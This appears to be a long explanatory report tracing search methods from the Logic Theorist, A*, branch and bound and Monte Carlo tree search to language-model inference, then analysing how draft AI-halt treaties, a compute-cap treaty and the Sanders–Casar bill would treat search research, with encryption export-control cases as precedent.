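Newell and Simon's program, now called the Logic Theorist, relied on heuristics, rules of thumb similar to those people use to solve problems. Two decades later, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they defined a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of possible solutions. These are older names for the verifier and the proposer. They argued that a good generator matters more than a large search. The trees that chess programs of the time searched sometimes had a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. A language model is a selective generator in their sense, because it rarely proposes any of the countless meaningless strings of tokens.

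Game-tree search is slightly older. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply worst for the computer. He thought chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that a solution would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems of a similar nature".

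Branch and bound comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. It solves problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Cook (2012) traces its components to a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who left part of the procedure to the user's judgment. *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems* (Land and Doig, 1960) turned them into an algorithm. Suppose the most profitable plan that allows fractions sends 2.5 trucks. The algorithm splits the problem into two branches, one with at most two trucks and one with at least three. If it finds a two-truck plan worth $96, and no plan in the second branch can be worth more than $94 even with fractions, it discards that second branch without searching it.

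In 1968, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A*, which looks for the cheapest route through a network. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* is guaranteed to find the cheapest route. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination works as h, because no road can be shorter than that.

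Universal search is the most general of these procedures and the least practical. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), Leonid Levin claimed that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added term that grows moderately with the length of the input. His 1973 paper didn't explain how to build one. Universal search runs every possible program, gives shorter programs more time, and checks whatever they output. If a program that is l bits long would find and verify a solution in time t, universal search takes at most about 2^l × t. For a program of only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰. A verifier is enough to find a solution in principle, but a practical search also needs a good proposer.

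Beam search came out of speech recognition. *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, describes a program that follows only a few of the best interpretations of a recording in parallel. In *The N-Best Algorithm* (1989), Chow and Schwartz changed this kind of search to return the N most likely sentences, so that separate language-processing software could choose among them. Translation researchers also used lists of candidates. Shen, Sarkar and Och trained programs to pick better translations from a list in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (2004), and Och, Gildea and colleagues combined many scores for each candidate into one in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*. Best-of-N sampling with a trained verifier differs mainly in drawing its candidates at random instead of listing the most probable ones.

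Monte Carlo tree search depends on a rule for dividing effort among uncertain options. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses such a rule, UCB1, for a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) combines tree search with random playouts in a Go program called Crazy Stone, which won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad. *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) applies UCB1 to tree search in an algorithm called UCT.

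### The same ten lines for a puzzle and a language model

The procedures have lasted because they leave open what a candidate is. The Python function below is a simple best-first search that takes a proposer and a scorer as arguments:

```python
def search(start, propose, score, rounds):
    waiting = [start]
    best = start
    for _ in range(rounds):
        current = max(waiting, key=score)
        waiting.remove(current)
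        for candidate in propose(current):
            waiting.append(candidate)
            best = max(best, candidate, key=score)
    return best
```

In each round, the function takes the highest-scoring candidate it has not yet extended, passes it to the proposer, and adds the new candidates to the waiting list. It also tracks the best candidate so far and returns it at the end.

In one puzzle, the goal is to get from 1 to 10, and each move either doubles the number or adds 3. The proposer lists the results of both moves, and the scorer measures how close each result is to 10.

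```python
def moves(n):
    return [n * 2, n + 3]

def closeness(n):
    return -abs(10 - n)

search(1, moves, closeness, rounds=5)
```

| Round | Number extended | New numbers | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8, 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16, 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 22, 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 14, 10 | 10 |

The search overshoots to 11, which is close to the target but can only grow. It then goes back to 7, which it had set aside in round 2, and finds 10.

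A programmer can use the function with a language model by supplying a different proposer and scorer. The task can again be to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Here `ask_model` sends the task, the current program and its failed tests to a language model and returns the model's reply.

```python
def revise(program):
    return [ask_model(task, program, failed_tests(program))
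            for _ in range(3)]

def tests_passed(program):
    return sum(passes(program, test) for test in tests)

search("", revise, tests_passed, rounds=5)
```

The search starts from an empty program. Suppose one of the three programs from round 1 sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry, and the other two crash. The sorting program passes the test on [3, 1, 2] but fails the one on [5, 5, 4], so it has the highest score and `search` extends it in round 2. The model receives the failing test, and one of its revisions removes duplicates before sorting. That version passes both tests, and `search` returns it after 15 calls to the model.

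The `search` function is unchanged. With `rounds=1` and a proposer that returns N independent answers, it performs best-of-N sampling. Monte Carlo tree search would need extra code to count visits and pass results back up the tree, but that code would not have to be specific to text either. An inspector who read only `search` could not tell whether it was written for a number puzzle or a language model.

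### Chess engines, schedules, circuits and molecules

Chess engines remain the best-known users of game-tree search. Shannon expected that a program examining every move would be slow and weak, and Newell and Simon still considered brute force unpromising in 1975. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* notes that brute force has been very successful since the 1970s, thanks to alpha-beta pruning and later refinements. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is worse than another already found. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, uses this method, while Leela Chess Zero and the Go engine KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. The founders of the field misjudged which kind of search would work in chess, so a regulator would probably also struggle to predict which search research will matter for language models.

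Branch and bound has wider economic uses. Airlines, factories and delivery companies describe many of their decisions as mixed integer linear programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023) calls the 1960 branch-and-bound algorithm the only available method for solving such problems in their general form. A better rule for choosing which branch to split next can therefore save time in any of these industries.

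A satisfiability solver looks for true-or-false values that meet every logical condition in a list. It sets one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also add a new condition after each contradiction so that they don't repeat the mistake. Chip designers use these solvers to check whether any input can make a circuit deviate from its specification. If the solver proves that none can, the design is correct in that respect.

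Synthesis planners work backwards from the molecule that a chemist wants to make. They propose reactions that could produce it from simpler molecules, then do the same for those molecules until they reach ingredients that a laboratory can buy. In 2018, Marwin Segler and colleagues published a planner that combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks trained on known reactions. The problem has the same AND–OR structure as AlphaProof's search, because only one of the alternative reactions has to work, but the laboratory needs every ingredient for that reaction.

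The Logic Theorist searched for formal proofs, as do automatic provers such as E and Vampire. These provers keep a pool of statements they have already derived, score them by features such as length, and work next on one that scores well. They do this without a language model, although a neural network can also supply the proof steps, as in AlphaProof.

A halt on research into search procedures would leave all of these systems running, but their developers could no longer freely improve them.

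### How a result about slot machines reaches a language model

UCB1 is an example of a result that moved between fields. Auer and colleagues measured a gambler's regret, the payout lost on average by not always playing the best machine. UCB1 chooses among machines with the same formula that UCT uses to choose among branches, with c set to √2.

For two machines whose average payouts differ by Δ, the paper proves that the regret after N plays is at most

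(8 ln N)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%. Compared with always playing the better machine, a gambler who chooses at random loses an average of 0.05 payouts per play, or 50,000 over a million plays. UCB1 guarantees an expected loss of at most about 1,100. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had already shown that this loss, called regret, must grow at least logarithmically with the number of plays, so for this version of the problem a better rule can reduce the constants but not the rate of growth.

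The proof holds for payouts from any source, as long as they stay within fixed limits and are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change. A programmer with three prompts for the same coding task can therefore treat each prompt as a slot machine that pays 1 if the resulting program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The 2002 theorem applies as long as the prompts, the model and the temperature stay the same. If a mathematician proved a better bound for another rule, the programmer could switch to that rule by changing one line of code.

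Applying the rule inside a tree was harder because the average result below a move changes as the search finds better replies, so the rewards no longer come from a fixed distribution. Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore needed a new proof that UCT's estimates converge, with bounds on the error along the way. They designed the method for planning problems in general and tested it in several domains. Go programmers adopted it quickly. Coulom explains in the talk *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that estimating a move's winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts, so it is better to concentrate them on the best moves. The talk describes applying the UCB rule at every position that the program has visited often enough and passing the average result up the tree. Coulom's 2006 paper had used a more complicated backup, which shifted gradually from the average towards the value of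 the best move as the number of simulations grew. Designers of searches over text still have to choose between averages and maximums.

Other fields also use exploration rules. Kissat_MAB, a satisfiability solver from 2021, uses a UCB rule to choose between two ways of picking its next variable. Thompson sampling, which Misaki and colleagues used to decide whether to write a new program or revise an old one, dates from a 1933 paper on comparing medical treatments.

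Objections to a method can also apply in more than one field. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a program that plans one decision at a time. UCB1 keeps losses low for a gambler, who pays for every play on a bad machine, but a planner loses only time when it simulates a bad move, because only the move it finally makes counts. The same criticism applies to code generation, where the user wants one good program and doesn't care how many bad ones the search tried.

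A rule that can be transferred immediately may not help right away. DeepSeek tried the approach of AlphaGo and AlphaZero for general reasoning and could not make it work. UCT also assumes a fixed list of moves, so Misaki and colleagues replaced it when they let a language model keep adding new branches.

### What is specific to language models

Some older search methods lose their guarantees when the candidates are text. A* needs an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost, and branch and bound needs a proven limit on the value of everything in a branch. Nobody knows how to calculate such a limit for a half-written argument. A program can still prune using a process reward model's scores, but it may discard the only sound solution, as in the fence example.

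Candidates also take far more computing time with language models. Stockfish can evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer, while a language model may take several seconds to write one function. Advances that speed up search over huge numbers of easily evaluated positions therefore do little for language models, which benefit more from advances that reduce the number of evaluations needed, such as better exploration rules.

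Some research is useful only for text. For example, a better way to divide written reasoning into steps would not help a route planner or a satisfiability solver, because their problems already define what a step is.

Much of the work on learned scorers is just as specific. A delivery company can calculate the length of a route exactly, and a chess program can recognise checkmate. Neither needs a model that detects false claims in a paragraph, or the second model that DeepSeek trained to check whether its verifier was inventing flaws. The idea of training a scorer transfers to other fields, as in rerankers for translation and AlphaGo's value network, but the step labels, critiques and training data for judging mathematical prose mostly don't.

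Some techniques for using hardware efficiently are general, and others work only with models that generate text token by token. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the chips have to read essentially all of it to produce one token. They can produce a token for each of fifty candidates during the same read, so generating candidates in batches takes much less chip time than generating them one after another. Batching suits best-of-N sampling well but not Monte Carlo tree search, because in tree search each result affects where the program should look next. Go programmers faced a similar problem and found a general remedy called virtual loss, in which the program temporarily counts each unfinished evaluation as a loss so that parallel searches spread out over different branches. With token-by-token models, the software can also compute the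 model's internal values once for an opening that several candidates share, then reuse them for all of those candidates.

In the comparisons by Huang and colleagues and in *From Static to Dynamic*, a better learned scorer raised accuracy more than a better search rule did. The larger gains in those tests therefore came from research that is mostly specific to language models. The comparisons don't cover tasks with a test suite or a proof checker, where the verifier is ordinary software and a general improvement to the search procedure could account for more of the gain.

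## What do proposals to restrict AI research say about inference-time methods?

Four texts show how differently a halt could treat research on search. Two are versions of an article by MIRI. The earlier, *Article VIII*, is from a model treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The later is from the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. The other two texts are the 2023 draft treaty for a compute cap and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

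Neither version of MIRI's article names best-of-N sampling, process reward models or tree search, so a researcher would have to rely on the general wording. Suppose an engineer finds a better rule for choosing which half-written answers a language model should extend, and a programmer improves the alpha-beta search in a chess engine. The texts would treat these two projects roughly as follows:

| Text | Better tree search for a language model | Better tree search for chess |
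|---|---|---|
| *Article VIII*, book version | Unclear | Restricted on a literal reading |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Unclear in the article, restricted according to the notes | Exempt as a specific application |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 | An "algorithmic improvement", but legal | An "algorithmic improvement", but legal |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Apparently legal, though the resulting system might not be | Apparently legal |

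### The version published with the book

The book version restricts any project that fits at least one of five kinds of research, two of which matter for search.

One proposed restriction covers improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would improve capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". The research has to improve a method of creating models. A training technique that makes the finished model cheaper to run would qualify, but the engineer's rule would not, because it works on a model that already exists. The words "deployment, or use" seem to include inference-time search, which gets more out of a model already in use, but they describe only the effect of the research.

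The result then depends on how the treaty defines these methods. Scher and colleagues define the same phrase in the November draft to include training algorithms, the generation of training data and post-training, which is further training after pre-training. Their definition excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. If the book's treaty uses the same definition, the engineer's rule falls outside this category.

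The other relevant category is research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". Alpha-beta pruning is a standard AI technique that involves no learning, so the treaty, read literally, restricts the chess programmer's work. It might also restrict the engineer's work, because a rule for exploring a tree isn't machine learning, even when a language model supplies the branches. A narrower reading would limit the category to new approaches to building advanced AI, since the article's stated purpose is to stop research that advances the frontier. Both projects would then probably be legal. Neither reading restricts the language-model search but permits the chess search.

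A footnote suggests that the drafters didn't want to rely on today's categories because some systems don't fit them. It gives the example of AlphaGo, whose development doesn't divide cleanly into pre-training, post-training and inference.

### The November 2025 version

The later version is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or undermine the agreement's verification. Its main category is improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems, but only if the improvements increase capabilities "significantly" or cut the required computation "dramatically". The article no longer mentions the efficiency of deployment or use.

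The engineer's rule isn't a training method, so this category doesn't cover it. However, the article introduces its list with "includes", which leaves room for other kinds of research. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in the algorithms used in "pre-training, post-training, and inference". They evidently intended to cover work like the engineer's, but the article doesn't say so. The omission could matter because governments normally interpret a treaty by its text first and use the drafters' commentary to resolve ambiguities.

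Even if the article covers inference, the engineer's rule would fall under it only if it advanced AI "materially", and the draft sets no threshold for this. Land's search system beat GPT-5.2 by 20 points, while tree search in *From Static to Dynamic* beat best-of-N sampling by at most about two points. An official could reasonably restrict the research behind the larger gain and ignore the research behind the smaller one. But researchers rarely know how large a gain will be before they run the experiment, and many small gains can add up to a large one.

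This version is much less likely to restrict the chess programmer's work, because it exempts research on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. It encourages such work in fields like drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics, and in "other specialized applications", which could include chess.

This exemption doesn't fit general algorithms well. Kocsis and Szepesvári designed UCT for planning problems in general, so their paper had no single application. Under this agreement, someone who published a comparable algorithm would need officials to decide that it didn't materially advance AI toward superintelligence, but the exemption would probably apply if they presented it as an improvement to a chess engine. Scientific discovery is also exempt, but the researchers who searched for quantum circuits ran their loop of writing, measuring and revising programs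 on a general-purpose model, and others could use the same loop for unrelated tasks.

Under the article, restricted research can also include work outside machine learning. In the notes, the drafters say they might restrict brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms or "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", meaning symbolic programs such as the Logic Theorist) if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect such alternatives to need far less computing power than current methods, so a cap on training compute wouldn't stop them. They also worry that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop something the definition doesn't cover.

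### Search that produces training data, and the training of verifiers

Both versions apply much more clearly when the results of a search go into training. The November definition lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and expert iteration uses search to generate data. If a company runs a search for customers in the morning and trains a model on the results in the afternoon, the search is part of a training method only in the afternoon. An engineer who improved the search would improve both uses, and could honestly describe the work as research on either.

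Verifiers are also closer to the restricted categories than search procedures are, because developers have to train them. A better way to train a process reward model changes the verifier's parameters, though not those of the model that writes the answers. Whether the November version covers research on such a method would depend on whether officials considered the verifier a general-purpose AI system. The case for restricting the research would be stronger if the developer used the verifier's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning.

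A restriction on verifier research would cover the work that produced the larger gains in tests with learned scorers and would mostly spare other fields. But it would also affect process supervision, which OpenAI presented as a safety method. The November article exempts specific applications but not safety research.

### Who would decide, and what they could forbid

In both versions, an international body called the Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two classes, "controlled" and "prohibited" (the book version calls the second "banned"). Governments have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They may not conduct prohibited research, and they have to stop everyone in their territory from conducting it. Neither version gives criteria for choosing between the classes, so the engineer's project could continue under supervision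 or become illegal, depending on what the division decided.

The limits on sharing apply only to the prohibited class. A government may not assist, encourage or share such research, and assistance includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues made the list this long to stop people from avoiding the rules by splitting a project between countries. They give the example of a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

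Neither version says whether methods published before the agreement would remain legal to teach. The main category refers to "improvements", which suggests that a lecturer could still explain UCT. A tree search method published a month before the agreement took effect would be a harder case.

The division would answer researchers' questions about whether a project is restricted, and it could also change the boundary. Under the November draft, the director of the coalition's technical body can change the boundary immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless it is approved by an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If someone published a search procedure that made existing models far more capable, the director could restrict further work on it the same day, but either government could let the restriction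 lapse a month later.

The ordinary procedure for changing the boundary is less clear. Article VIII refers to a process in Article III, which lists the articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change. Article VIII is not on that list, although the emergency clause names it. This looks like a drafting error, but it affects the part of the agreement that most needs revision.

The rules could also affect people who never meant to work on AI. The November draft requires each government to set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. If a group working on delivery routes found a better tree search that turned out to make language models much stronger, the group might have to report the result instead of publishing it, even though its project was exempt when it started.

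When a reader asked what category could capture most research toward artificial general intelligence and still be politically viable, Aaron Scher replied that MIRI's team had no good answers about the details of Article VIII. He thought this was reasonably likely to be his next big project.

### What the approved-methods list covers

The November draft also introduces an approved-methods list, the AI Technique Whitelist. It requires permission for new techniques only in training runs above 10²² FLOP. Before such a run, the developer has to submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China then check that the code uses only techniques on the list.

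A company could therefore serve customers with a new search procedure that isn't on the list, unless the procedure came from prohibited research. For training, the list also helps detect restricted research. According to Scher and colleagues, an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done such research.

This check could miss search used to make training data. If the company generates its practice programs months before the training run, the training code may contain nothing new. The inspectors would see the saved programs, but not necessarily the procedure that produced them.

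A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. One round of the company's search and training uses about 5 × 10²² FLOP combined. If officials counted the search and treated successive rounds as a single run, two rounds would roughly reach the limit and a third would exceed it.

### A treaty that lowers the cap instead

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture wrote in 2023, has the broadest definition of the four texts. It counts as an "algorithmic improvement" any advance in AI techniques that reduces the computation, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced systems, or that improves AI capabilities. It sets no minimum size for the gain and isn't limited to general-purpose systems. The treaty's definition of AI includes software agents that plan and make decisions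 to achieve goals, so a better search method counts whether it is for chess or for language models.

None of the treaty's articles prohibits algorithmic improvements. Governments would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those above 10²¹, and meet at least once a year to review the limits. Miotti expects the limits to fall as algorithms improve, and says the discovery of new prompting techniques, for example, would justify lowering them. The same reasoning would apply to a new search method, since search, like prompting, leaves a model's weights unchanged.

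This approach doesn't restrict researchers, but it burdens people who build and use models. By Forethought's rule of thumb, using 10,000 times as much inference compute improves performance as much as increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. If a new search method made that much inference worthwhile, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to keep the best permitted performance from rising. The treaty bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, so a lower cap could outlaw models that were legal when they were trained.

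The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation went into training. If a model performed at human level on a wide variety of tasks only with the help of a search program, the combination might therefore be illegal even though the model and the search program were each legal on their own.

### What the Sanders bill does about research

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act restricts AI systems, and its sponsors' descriptions mention no separate limit on algorithms research. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models. The ban on development matters most for researchers. Publishing a better tree search isn't by itself developing an AI system, but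 building the search around a strong model might count as developing superintelligence if the combination met the definition.

The sponsors described that definition in two ways during September. Their early summary covers systems that match human performance or "can easily be modified" to do so. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains and does not mention modification. Press releases simplify bills, so the legal definition may still include systems that can easily be modified.

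The reference to modification matters because adding a search program is one of the easiest ways to modify a model. If the bill contains the phrase and it covers such additions, publishing a powerful search method could make an already released model prohibited, even if nobody had yet combined the two. Publishing the method would not break any rule about research, but companies that kept distributing the model could be violating the ban.

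It is also unclear what the bill's ban on "AI building AI" covers. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar called the target "recursive self-improvement", which the article explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Expert iteration trains a model on its own best answers, but people usually choose the problems, supply the tests and start each round. The Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ideas for training another model is closer to that description, although people chose the goals and judged the results. If the ban applied only to work done without human input, a developer might avoid it by having someone approve each round.

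### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues make a conditional case for restricting research, which they call mainly descriptive: if governments want to prevent superintelligence, they have to stop the research aimed at creating it. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near or very dangerous has little reason to accept the limits. Someone who accepts the goal could still think that restricting training methods is enough, since the yearly efficiency gains the drafters cite are for training.

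The ban on teaching and publishing conflicts with academic freedom. Academics normally choose their research topics and publish what they find, and under this agreement an international body could forbid both. In the United States, the ban would also raise a free speech question. The drafters compare their restrictions to American nuclear law, which treats certain information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and they concede that the courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have done so after the government tried to stop a publication about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

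In reply, Scher and colleagues point out that scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. This is good evidence that researchers will restrain themselves when they see a danger, but it is weaker support for a ban on teaching, because the guidelines were voluntary and applied to experiments that could be dangerous in themselves. Any harm from a lecture on tree search would depend on what other people later did with the method.

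Another objection is that the limits would damage useful science. Scher and colleagues respond that their proposal exempts applications and that they hope damage outside AI will be negligible, but they accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. Search poses a difficulty because the same research often belongs to both AI and other fields.

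The drafters also argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a new system will become dangerous. They say waiting would make the necessary controls more intrusive, since governments would have to control inference too once a model could do serious harm or automate much of AI development just by running. The sponsors claim in a release reprinted by Orlando Advocate that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true in the sense the drafters mean, their argument would now support limits on running searches as well as on studying them.

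The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, because officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they consider the alternative worse. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with one to ten people. To limit abuse, they suggest defining officials' powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent. Their comparison supports preventing superintelligence in general, but it doesn't show how much a limit on research adds to a limit on training, or whether the addition is worth the extra surveillance.

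Vague boundaries make these problems worse, especially when the penalties are heavy. The drafters think penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A mathematician who couldn't tell whether a new search rule was restricted might avoid the subject. The division could reduce this effect by answering questions quickly and publishing its decisions, but the draft sets no deadline for answers. The division's discretion could also weaken the restrictions, because companies and governments would press it to define them narrowly. The agreement could then permit much of the research it was written to stop.

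## What happened when earlier rules tried to control algorithms?

Governments have written rules for software that is hard to separate from ordinary mathematics and programming. The United States has mostly used export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The European Union regulates AI products and exempts research. Several first drafts covered far more than officials needed, and how officials narrowed them is useful for judging a limit on search methods.

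### Encryption and the Snuffle program

In the early 1990s, US arms-export rules treated encryption software as a munition but didn't cover hash functions, which use similar mathematics. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the file hasn't changed, but nobody can recover the file from it, so a hash function can't carry a secret message by itself.

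Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. The general recipe for such a cipher is short. The sender and the receiver share a secret key k. For each block of the message m, the program hashes the key together with a value s that keeps changing, such as a counter or the previous block of encrypted text. It then combines the result with the message:

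c = m ⊕ H(k, s)

Here H is the hash function, c is the encrypted block, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the message is the letter "H", which computers store as 01001000, and the hash comes out as 10110101. The encrypted block is 11111101. The receiver computes the same hash, applies ⊕ again and gets back 01001000. Someone without the key can't compute the hash and sees what look like random bits.

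Nearly all the difficult mathematics was in the hash function, which anyone could already export. The rules controlled a wrapper of a few lines, which a competent programmer could write in an afternoon.

Bernstein wanted to publish the algorithm, its source code and an explanatory paper, and to discuss them at conferences and in classrooms. He first had to submit his ideas for government review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

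In 1996 the US government moved most encryption software to the Export Administration Regulations, which cover products with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed a licence to send encryption source code to almost every country (Fromer 2001, *Constitutional Law*). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet. Officials told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing his code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it included controlled software (*Junger v. Daley*, Sixth Circuit, 2000). A reader abroad could therefore buy the book and type in the program.

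### Code as speech

Bernstein and Junger argued that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, according to RCFP's *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a report by a press-freedom group. She concluded that the rules were a prior restraint because they made people get permission before speaking. A licensing system for speech can be lawful only if any delay is brief and specified, and if it allows a quick appeal in which the government must prove the need for suppression.

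That opinion is no longer a precedent. The Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Hug, 1999). The larger panel never decided the question because the government changed the regulations first.

Junger's case produced a ruling that lasted. Chief Judge Martin recounts in the appeal opinion, *Junger v. Daley*, that the trial court had found encryption source code not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment does protect source code. It didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the trial court, noting that the government had amended the regulations after oral argument. The judges also accepted that a court may consider what code does, as well as what it expresses, when it weighs the government's reasons for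 a restriction.

The January 2000 amendment let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, as long as they notified the government. Since 2021, they have had to notify it only for non-standard cryptography.

A US ban on publishing search algorithms would face the same constitutional question. The ten-line `search` function both explains a method to readers and carries it out on a computer. Judging by *Junger*, a court would probably treat a ban on publishing it as a restriction on speech, though the ban could still be lawful. Neither case concerned a limit on running software, so they are more useful to a researcher who wants to describe a search than to a company that wants to use one.

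### Why published research is exempt

The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to most public science. Section 734.7 excludes information and software already published, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. Encryption software was an exception to the rule on published material, which is why Bernstein and Junger couldn't simply publish.

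If a mathematician proves a better bound for the slot-machine problem behind UCT and submits the proof to a journal, the proof is exempt from export controls. The exemption doesn't apply if an engineer finds the same result at a company that keeps it as a trade secret. The company would then need a licence to export it if the government had put that kind of technology on its control list and the destination required one. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

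This exemption suits export controls because they are meant to keep knowledge from foreign rivals, and a licence requirement achieves little once those rivals can read a paper. It would suit a halt badly, because a halt is meant to stop anyone, at home or abroad, from learning how to make AI more capable. If published research were exempt, the engineer could escape the restriction by posting the new rule online, where every laboratory could use it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead forbids publishing prohibited research.

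### A list of whole fields

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) as a request for comments. A new law, the Export Control Reform Act, had required the bureau to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The notice listed fourteen categories in which officials might look for such technologies. Its eleven examples under AI included neural networks, genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning, expert systems and "Planning (e.g., scheduling, game playing)".

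Read literally, that list includes chess engines, airline schedules and AlphaZero. Officials wanted the public to help them identify specific technologies within each category, and did not propose to control everything on the list. They also said they were not trying to control fundamental research. The law required them to consider whether other countries were developing a technology, whether a control would slow its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. After requests for more time, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the comment deadline to 10 January 2019.

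The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a civil liberties group, argued in a comment that many of the listed fields were not emerging. It cited an earlier comment by the Center for Data Innovation (2018), which pointed out that companies had been using expert systems for almost 40 years. The Center for Democracy & Technology compared controls on openly available AI to export controls on electricity. It suggested that officials first check whether a technology was already mainstream, open-source or publicly available, and which countries could already build it. Monte Carlo tree search would have failed that check because it had been public for more than a decade.

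Jason Matheny, then director of a security research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) that software is a poor target for controls because people can easily copy or steal it, and because nobody can practically list all the principles, algorithms, models, weights and datasets involved. He predicted that an ambiguous rule would lead conscientious researchers to share too little while brazen ones exploited the ambiguity. He accepted narrow controls on some products, such as tools for automated censorship or mass surveillance.

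Intel objected that controls on immature technology would slow its development, partly because companies would have to get licences for some of their own employees. Intel sells AI hardware, so its opposition is no surprise. Matheny's argument is harder to discount because he supported export controls on chip-making equipment in the same letter.

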